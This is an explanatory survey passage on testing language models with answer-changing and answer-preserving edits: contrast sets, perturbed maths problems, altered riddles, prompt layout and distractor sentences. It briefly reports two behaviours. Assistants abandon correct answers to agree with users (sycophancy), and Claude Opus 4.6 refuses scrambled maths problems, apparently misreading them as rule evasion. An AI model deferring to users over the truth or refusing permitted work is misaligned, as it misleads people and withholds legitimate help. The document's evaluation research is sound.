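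When a model makes scattered errors, its consistency must be lower than either score, because consistency requires several correct answers for each item. The film reviews have one edit per item, so if a model's successes on the two versions were independent, its consistency would be 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, which is close to the actual figure.

The last row tests whether a parser can tell which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser's consistency was 17.3%, whereas independent errors would have given about 30%. The scores imply that it got exactly one version right in about three-quarters of the pairs. Since there are only two plausible attachments, it must usually have chosen the same one both times. The parser scored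 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis.

The edits could have made the items harder, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had edited. The researchers' scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points.

Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but the grammar edits took 15 minutes each. Because experts made the edits, they could choose exactly what to test and record the type of each edit. On the arithmetic questions, for example, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. The experts also avoided looking at a model's answers while editing, so that the items wouldn't target one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't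 prove that a model has none, because nobody can try every possible edit.

### Edits by paid workers

Paid workers can write far more edits than a few experts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had paid workers revise items from SNLI, a language inference dataset whose hypotheses often reveal the label. For the training set alone, workers wrote about 6,600 revisions of about 1,670 premise-hypothesis pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis.

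Revising only the premise lets the tester change the correct label while keeping the hypothesis fixed. Suppose the premise is "A man is walking his dog in the park" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside", which contradicts it. If a worker changes the premise to "Everyone has gone indoors", the hypothesis becomes true. The word "nobody" appears in both versions, so it no longer indicates the label.

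A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original test items, 74.3% on those with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on those with a revised premise. A model that relies on clues in the hypothesis would be expected to score in this order. When only the premise changes, those clues remain and still favour the old label, whereas a worker who writes a new hypothesis may add clues that favour the new one. A simpler model given only the hypotheses scored 69% on the original test, but 44% after training on a mixture of original and revised items.

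However, workers give the tester less control over what changes. Gardner and colleagues advise against using workers for contrast sets because it is hard to explain to non-experts what a dataset should test. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers may rely on simple patterns and edit only a few of the features that determine the answer. If most of them reversed a sentence's meaning by adding "not", a model could pass the test by looking for "not".

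### Templates and reversed problems

A program can produce any number of versions of a problem from a template and a rule for calculating the answer. Stolfo and colleagues built their arithmetic pairs this way, including the one about Ruby's candies. Nearly all the work is in writing the template and the rule. The tester has almost complete control, because only the numbers change and the program calculates the new answer.

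But the method of solution stays the same, so these edits can't show whether a model would notice that it needs a different method. The edits have also become easier for models. An earlier set of templates, Functional-MATH, had cut the scores of models up to GPT-4 by 58 to 80% in relative terms. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on similar edits and found no gaps that large.

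*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates problems that require a different calculation from the original. A program hides one number in a problem, states the original answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. Mark's problem would become "Mark has 12 trees, plants some more and then has 25. How many did he plant?" The answer, 13, is already known from the original problem. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each problem in natural language and then tries to solve it, and the researchers keep the problem only if the model's answer matches the hidden number. This check takes little human time, but it may discard good problems that Gemini can't solve.

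In tests of 20 open models on six benchmarks, reversal raised some scores and lowered others. Qwen3-32B fell from 74.9% to 61.9% on a set of everyday problems that mix arithmetic with common sense, while Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on a 2025 mathematics competition. A change in accuracy is a poor measure of sensitivity here because a reversed problem can be easier or harder than the original.

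How often a model repeats the original problem's answer is more informative. This happened in 2.9% of answers on a benchmark from 2021, but 0.4% on the 2025 competition and 0.2% on a benchmark from 2026. The older problems are more likely to have been in the training data, so the pattern fits memorisation, although Zhao and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem.

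### Familiar problems with new answers

The hardest test of this kind changes a problem that models are likely to have memorized so that the memorized solution is wrong. In MATH-Perturb, twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a collection of American high school competition problems. They gave each problem a simple edit, which leaves the original method usable, and a separate hard edit, which makes that method fail. Both edits change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible, and a second person checked each new answer.

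Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Problems with hard edits also require more mathematics, which could lower scores even when a model notices the change. The researchers therefore read the incorrect answers to check whether the models had overlooked the edits.

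In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten seated around a table, and the probability that they are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle has to present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer becomes 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that the three must be sitting consecutively, ignored the order and answered 1/12.

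In another case, the original problem asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest one. On 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed all the solutions (10 and 13), as the original problem had asked, instead of giving only 10.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of these two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors after hard edits matched the original answer. A test that counts only repeats of the original answer would therefore miss cases where a model applies the old method to the new problem and gets a new wrong answer. Showing a model the original problem with its solution helped with some of the hard edits and misled the model on others, for a net gain of less than five points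 in most cases.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used much easier problems. For its benchmark, RoR-Bench, 17 people collected brain teasers and children's puzzles from Chinese websites and changed a phrase or so in each. They had to change more than the numbers, because models already handled number changes well, and each new problem had to have one reasonable answer. After moderators checked the results, 158 pairs of text problems remained, along with some about images. In one pair, two cars start at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

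The models did far worse on the altered problems. The table gives average scores over five attempts, judged by GPT-4o. The last column shows scores when the models were told to take the problem literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
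| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

On average, scores fell by 52 points. Of the altered problems, 32 had no solution, and the models were especially bad at recognising this. No model got more than 15% of these right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 3%. But these problems don't explain most of the drop. Without them, o1 would still have scored only about 34% on the altered problems.

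Difficulty is also unlikely to explain a failure when the edit makes the problem trivial. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested models on famous puzzles and on trivialised versions of them. Models did very well on the originals but tended to fail on the trivialised versions, even when they could solve differently described problems that required the same logic. The resemblance to the famous puzzle therefore seems to have misled them.

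Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made similar edits to 30 popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the reader has to explain how this is possible. The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the correct answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

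Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each item ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they gave an inventive explanation when the correct one was literal.

The study also links these errors to memorization more directly than most studies do. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued the riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

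One hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on genuine riddles and 80.5% on altered ones. Ordinary people can therefore solve the altered riddles, but the study didn't test whether they resist a remembered answer better than models do, because the researchers excluded cases where a participant already knew the riddle.

### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

A user who asks when two cars driving apart will meet may have meant to write that they were driving toward each other. A model that answers "2.3 hours" may have detected the odd wording, treated it as a mistake and answered the intended question. Someone who wants help with a badly copied school problem might prefer that answer.

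Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an instruction before each problem, guaranteeing that the problem was correct and telling the model to answer it exactly as written. If models scored low mainly because they assumed the changes were typing errors, this should have removed most of the gap. Scores on the altered problems rose by only about five points on average, although o1, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Pro gained around 11. Some models may therefore have sometimes corrected supposed errors, but this accounts for a small part of the gap.

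The instruction is an imperfect test because guaranteeing that a problem is correct could suggest that it has a solution, which would be misleading for the 32 that have none. Scores on those problems still rose, from 13.8% to 26.9% for o1. But the instruction lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they disputed the definition of fairness.

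The tester could get different evidence by asking the model, after it answers, which way the cars were driving. If it replies that they were driving apart and that it treated this as a mistake, it probably detected the change and chose to answer a different question. If it replies that they were driving toward each other, it probably missed the change. But the follow-up question may prompt the model to reread the problem, so the reply isn't reliable evidence of how it read the problem the first time. A better response mentions the oddity unprompted and answers both readings, and a fair scoring rule should give credit for that.

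The wording of the edit matters too. The Chinese text of the car problem says clearly that the cars move apart, but the published English translation says they travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving toward each other. The old answer would therefore be a reasonable response to the English version.

The typing-error explanation is plausible when the altered problem is strange or has no solution, but much less so for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, since the altered text makes more sense than the original. It also doesn't fit the request for the smallest integer, which is ordinary in a mathematics problem.

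### Has the failure shrunk?

The first models that reasoned at length were not clearly better at handling these edits. On RoR-Bench, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 beat most other models on the original problems but not consistently on the altered ones. Turning on long reasoning made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

More recent reasoning models have done better on a related medical test. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions that seem to call for a routine response but contain a fact that rules it out. In one, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert, which would normally be a reason to scan for bleeding in the brain. But the patient was born without a brain, so the right choice is to gather more information.

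Five physicians averaged 66%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, but its score didn't differ significantly from the physicians', and neither did those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. Models without extended reasoning did worse. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%. The questions weren't paired with versions that lacked the unusual fact, so the results don't show whether a model would have answered those versions correctly. Still, the results suggest that stronger reasoning makes it easier to override a familiar response.

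The riddle study tested nine models on the same pairs of genuine and altered riddles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops from genuine to altered riddles, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest. But Claude Opus 4.6, another 2026 model, also had one of the largest drops. All nine models answered without extended reasoning and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so they might do better if they could reason through the question first.

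Models also continue to make errors on altered versions of other classic puzzles. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which switching is the wrong choice, and several models still recommended switching. These errors have become less common in some of the strongest models, particularly when they reason before answering, but they were still easy to provoke in 2026.

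### Patients whose condition worsens

Software that is supposed to warn doctors can be dangerous if it lacks sensitivity. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) examines models that use 48 hours of intensive care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Their inputs are mostly measurements, and they are not language models, but the same kind of edit can test them. The usual test on held-out records reveals little about how the models handle rare emergencies, partly because only 13% of the patients in the main dataset died.

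The researchers started with real records of patients who had survived and whose readings were healthy. They then moved one vital sign, such as temperature or blood pressure, into a critical range and left the others unchanged. A useful model should raise its estimate of the risk. They tested a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and two neural networks designed for data that change over time. The three models recognised 37.7%, 37.8% and 22.4% of these cases.

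The weakest of them, a network that first processes each vital sign separately, raised its estimated risk to between 1 and 8% when body temperature fell below 34 °C, short of the 22% needed to classify the patient as high risk. It did not detect abnormally slow breathing and barely responded to changes in blood oxygen. The other network gave one patient with severe impairment on a standard coma scale a much higher chance of survival than one with moderate impairment. Across the synthetic cases for hospital deaths, the models missed 66% of the injuries.

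That percentage depends on how the researchers defined the correct answer. They labelled patients with persistently critical readings as deaths, although some of these patients would survive. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the labels for the rest came from published ranges of healthy and critical values. It is also unusual for a patient to have one extreme reading when the others are normal.

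An isolated extreme value may come from a faulty sensor, like a typing error in text. But the abnormal readings in these tests lasted for all 48 hours, so a momentary fault is an unlikely reason to ignore them. The flat responses are a problem whatever each patient's correct label is. As in CheckList's directional tests, the tester only needs to know which way the prediction should move, and a patient whose blood oxygen stays dangerously low for two days is at greater risk than the same patient with normal oxygen.

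## Text edits that leave the correct answer unchanged

Answer-preserving edits are usually easier to write than answer-changing ones, because nobody has to work out a new answer. But the tester has to be sure that the edit doesn't affect the answer, and this gets harder as the edits move from the spelling of a problem to its content. The table shows the main types of edit applied to Mark's problem, where the answer is 25.

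| Edit | Example | What an unwarranted change may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Mark, who already has 12 trees, adds 13" | Dependence on a familiar phrasing |
| Layout and typing errors | "Mrak has 12 tress" | Trouble reading untidy text |
| New names | Maria and her apples | An answer tied to particular words, as in a memorized problem |
| New numbers, same answer | 5 trees, then 20 more | Memorized numbers, or mistakes in arithmetic |
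| Irrelevant sentence | The neighbour has 7 trees | A habit of using every number in the text |
| User's opinion | "I think it's 27" | Deference to the user |

A changed answer can also have more mundane causes. The model may answer the same question differently each time, or the scoring program may fail to recognise a correct answer in new wording.

### Layout and answer matching

The best-known early result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied layout details such as capital letters, spaces and the separators between parts of a prompt. It reported the *spread*, the difference between a model's accuracy with the best layout and with the worst. For the open model LLaMA-2-13B, the spread reached 76 percentage points. The spread can only grow as the tester tries more layouts, but 76 points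 is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent instability comes from the scoring. Many multiple-choice evaluations compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of checking the answer it writes. A change of layout can shift these probabilities even if the model would have written the same answer. Other evaluations search the output for a fixed pattern and mark a correct answer as wrong if it doesn't match.

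To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and the format of the answer options. They scored the answers both in the traditional way and by asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On competition mathematics, where the traditional scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

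This is strong evidence that careless scoring can exaggerate the effect of layout. It is weaker evidence that models are robust, because average accuracy can stay the same while the answers to individual questions change in both directions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which they present as a sign of stability. But for the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. The templates also left the question itself unchanged, so the study doesn't show how models respond to typing errors or distracting sentences.

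### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases in 2026

*Brittlebench* tests a wider range of edits on newer models. It groups them by what they do to the text:

- Word-level edits introduce typing errors, delete small words, split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
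- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary or the grammar, or rewrites the question freely.

The researchers count an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer is still correct and the question contains everything needed to reach it. Word-level edits are the most likely to break this rule, so the researchers had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds. It found five in which the edit removed or altered crucial information, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" that connected two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample by the same rule, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

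The check shows that a careful reader could still answer the edited questions, but not that they are as easy to read as the originals. By default, the program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, a much higher rate than most people's. A fair comparison would measure how much accuracy people lose on the same text.

The next table gives the average loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most damaging edit in each group.

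| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits hurt every model, and the two commercial models did about as badly as the open ones. Paraphrases made little difference except to GPT-5. The effect may have been small because models have learned to handle different phrasings, or because GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, made the questions clearer. Writing out its reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss on three of the most damaging word-level edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

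The answer-matching objection applies here too. The models had to put their answer between two fixed tags, and the scoring program ignored anything outside them. When Llama 3.1-8B saw worked examples first, putting quotation marks around the prompt cut its accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing would have scored roughly 20 to 25%, so the model must often have given no answer the program could read, unless the quotation marks made it favor wrong options. A tester can avoid this problem by recording unreadable answers separately.

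On a programming benchmark, models copied misspellings from the edited prompts into their code. One wrote "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code failed even though its logic was right. Such errors matter to someone who wants working code, but they aren't evidence of poor reasoning.

### Dividing the variance

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a given version of a question correctly and 0 if it does not. The total variance splits into two parts:

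Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)],

where D is the question and P is the edit. The first part is how much the average score varies from question to question. The second is how much the score varies between versions of the same question, averaged over the questions. The *brittleness score* is the second part as a share of the total.

Suppose a model answers two questions in four versions each, and gets every version of the first right but only half the versions of the second. The variance between the questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125, so the brittleness score is two-thirds. If the model had gotten every version of the second question wrong, the score would be zero.

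Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These figures are upper limits on the effect of the edits, because the researchers ran each version only once and couldn't separate that effect from random variation between runs.

The brittleness score is also easy to misread because it is a share of the variance, so it can be high even when few answers change. A model that answers 100 questions in ten versions each, and misses just one version of each of ten questions, is 99% accurate. Its brittleness score is still 91%, because its few errors are on questions it otherwise answers correctly. More than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, comes from the edits, which the researchers attribute to models having nearly mastered the content. A brittleness score is therefore most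 useful alongside the number of answers that changed.

### Scrambled competition problems

Typing errors make text slightly harder to read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes much larger changes to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Its 13 edits include reversing the word order, interleaving two problems and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. A program can reverse every edit, and nearly all the prompts include instructions for undoing it.

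GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is an unwarranted change, but it doesn't mean the model can't solve the problem.

Most of these edits preserve the answer but add a second task, because the model has to decode the text before it can do the mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from decoding. The best models lost little accuracy, which is good evidence of robustness because they had to succeed at both tasks. The other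 models' large losses are harder to interpret, since they could come from failing at either task.

### New names and numbers

Even replacing the names in a word problem can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) edited problems from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They either replaced the characters' names or changed the format of the numbers, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". They then tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on pairs of original and edited problems. The models went from a correct answer to a wrong one in 18 to 27% of the pairs with new names and 40 to 63% of those with reformatted numbers.

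The second result is surprisingly large for such a mild edit. The models had to write their answer after a row of hash signs, and a model that reads "5 dollars" may be more likely to write "18 dollars" there than "18". A strict grading program could then mark a correct answer wrong. Even if the numbers are right, they describe small models from 2023 and 2024, not frontier models.

Replacing the numbers in a problem usually changes the answer, so it is strictly a robustness edit only if the tester keeps the answer fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did. But researchers often replace numbers to check whether a model has memorized the published problems.

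*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the most influential test of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, producing 50 sets of 100 problems on which it tested 25 models. Changing only the names had a fairly small effect, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the original problems and averaged 79% on the new versions, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the middle of the range of new scores, as one would expect if some of the original problems had been in the training data.

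Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, because new names and numbers would not affect a student who understood the problems. The variation does show that the model solved some versions of a problem and not others, but purely random errors would produce at least as much variation. If Gemma2-9B had a 79% chance of getting each problem right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with the actual 3.

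### Were the drops real?

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. But the original score came from only 100 problems, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score about 4 points too high or too low on a set of that size. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued for a test that allows for error in both the original and new scores. Under that test, the drops are not statistically significant. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the critics' assumptions, but they defend their own assumptions.

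However, a test that treats the original and new problems as unrelated samples is too conservative, because each new problem comes from one of the originals. To account for this, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change in accuracy.

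Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close. When they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. In another experiment, they changed the eight worked examples that came before each problem, rewriting the solutions in plainer language, in a more structured form or as computer code. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any of the new formats.

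The other 12 models may still have been affected, since a test with 100 templates could easily miss a real drop of two or three points. Most of the models' scores moved in the same direction, but this is weak evidence of a real effect because they all answered the same problems, and an unusually easy original set would have raised all their original scores. Some of the smaller open models probably did worse on the new versions, partly because the arithmetic was harder, but the evidence does not support a general conclusion that language models can't reason.

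### Irrelevant sentences

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a single irrelevant sentence to school maths problems. They chose 100 problems from GSM8K that at least one of their methods could solve and generated the added sentences from templates. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, and the added sentence says that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. The templates varied the sentence's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to the people in the problem, and the size of its number. The researchers checked by hand that none of the sentences affected the answer. The full dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, of which they used 4,000.

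OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems when prompted with an example of step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 72.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added to the problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less than the topic. In one problem, Maria's bar of soap lasts two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model calculated as though Maria bought soap every ten months.

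The study also reports that a model solved every version of a problem, each with an added sentence, for only 6% of the 100 problems. This sounds worse than it is because each problem appeared about 40 times in the sample. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of success each time would solve all 40 versions of only 13% of the problems.

The distraction was partly avoidable. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the prompt told the model it could ignore irrelevant information, and to 88.1% when the researchers took the most common of 20 answers. At least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7% of the problems. So the model could solve nearly all of them, but the added sentence made it less reliable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on problems with strong distractors also helped models do better, both on similar problems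 and on unfamiliar ones.

GSM-NoOp, a variant of GSM-Symbolic, adds statements that seem relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement didn't generally help.

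### Is the extra clause really irrelevant?

People normally mention things for a reason, so if someone asks how many kiwis Oliver has and adds that five were small, a listener may wonder whether the small ones count. A model that leaves them out might be making a reasonable guess about what the question means.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this objection with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style for 945 problems. On the full set, accuracy dropped by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those 117 problems, accuracy was within two points of the score without the added clause, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

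One added clause failed because it said that bags of the same item had contained 8 kg each last season, which left two possible weights for a bag. A clause offering a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors passed because the problem involved a smaller purchase. To rule out the discount, a model has to compare the size of the purchase with the 50-anchor minimum.

The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the researchers used the version that was current when GSM-Symbolic came out. The drop disappeared for that model too, so the choice of clauses must be the explanation, rather than two years of progress. This weakens the original claim even for 2024 models.

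But the audit used a language model to decide which clauses were ambiguous, and that model may have rejected clauses that confuse language models, whether or not they would confuse a person. Rejecting those clauses would make the drop disappear even if the models were reasoning badly. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, as a second auditor, kept 36%, and the two agreed only weakly. The drop was indistinguishable from zero under either auditor, which is reassuring, but human judgments would be better evidence.

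Some of the original errors are also hard to excuse as reasonable readings. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The stated prices are today's, so the answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and gave last year's total, $261.90. The objection therefore explains a good part of the published drop but not every error in it. A tester can avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that rules out the other reading, such as one saying that Oliver keeps the small kiwis too.

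### The user's opinion

Suppose a user asks how many trees Mark will have and adds, "I think it's 27." The correct answer is still 25. A model that switches to 27 shows *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of the truth.

The founding study of this behaviour in AI assistants, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), tested five assistants on factual questions, with and without a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. The remark lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in a LLaMA 2 model. In another test, the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers traced part of the problem to the assistants' training on people's judgments of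 which responses were better, because people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. The assistants in the study are long obsolete, so these percentages are not an estimate of how current models behave.

This edit is harder to classify than the others because a user's claim can be evidence. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 60%, and the user, who is right about such questions 80% of the time, says B. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, the probability of B becomes

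(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73,

and the model should switch. If it had started out 99% sure of A, the probability of B would rise only to about 4%, and it should keep its answer. A user who is right half the time on such a question provides no evidence at all.

So a change of answer is clearly unjustified only if the input settles the question or the user has no special knowledge. Mark's problem meets the first condition, since the text gives both numbers and the user's guess doesn't change them. Questions of fact often don't meet it, because the model has to rely on an imperfect memory. A model that gives some weight to users' suggestions will lose accuracy in a test where the suggestions are always wrong, even if doing so would make it more accurate with users who are usually right.

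The user's reasons also matter. "I think it's 27, because he planted 15" introduces a new fact, so the model can no longer assume that the original text is right. The model could answer 25 for the problem as written and point out the conflict. "Are you sure?" contains almost no information about the trees, so it is a cleaner test. It may still be a good reason to check the working, but not to change an answer that the check confirms.

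To tell whether a model treats a user's suggestions as evidence or simply defers to the user, a tester can include both correct and wrong suggestions and state how reliable their source is. If the model gives equal weight to suggestions from the user and from a stranger with the same record, it is treating both as evidence. If it follows the user more often, the difference measures deference. The test also needs a version with an added remark that suggests no answer, because extra text can itself affect a model. In *Brittlebench*, adding an emotional phrase that gave no reason to change the answer lowered GPT-5's average accuracy by 4.1 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.6.

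## Changing or removing the image evidence that decides the answer

Models that take images can also answer correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a photograph shows 12 trees in Mark's backyard and a model is asked how many there are. It may count the trees, or it may answer 12 because a similar photograph and question appeared in its training data. To find out which, a tester can edit the detail that decides the answer, degrade it, or remove the image.

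| Intervention | Example | Right response afterwards | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the detail | Add a thirteenth tree | 13 | Whether the model moves to the new correct answer |
| Degrade the detail | Blur the trees | 12 if the trees are still countable, otherwise "I can't tell" | Whether the output depends on that part of the image |
| Remove the image | Send only the question | Point out that the image is missing | Whether the text alone gives the answer away |

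Only the edit creates a new correct answer, so only the edit tests sensitivity directly.

### VisualFLIP

When Goyal and colleagues matched each question with two similar pictures in 2016, the pictures could differ in many ways at once. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, built a benchmark of 687 pairs in which the two images differ in one decisive detail. The question stays the same and the correct answer changes. There are four kinds of edit:

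- *Cardinality* edits change how many relevant objects there are, such as tiger faces in a cluttered scene.
- *Attribute* edits change a visible property, such as a color, a printed weight or the slope of a graph.
- *Spatial* edits move or turn something, for example so that a pencil line passes a set of shapes in a different order.
- *Logic* edits change a visible rule or correspondence. Turning a mirror in a diagram, for instance, sends a laser beam to a different endpoint.

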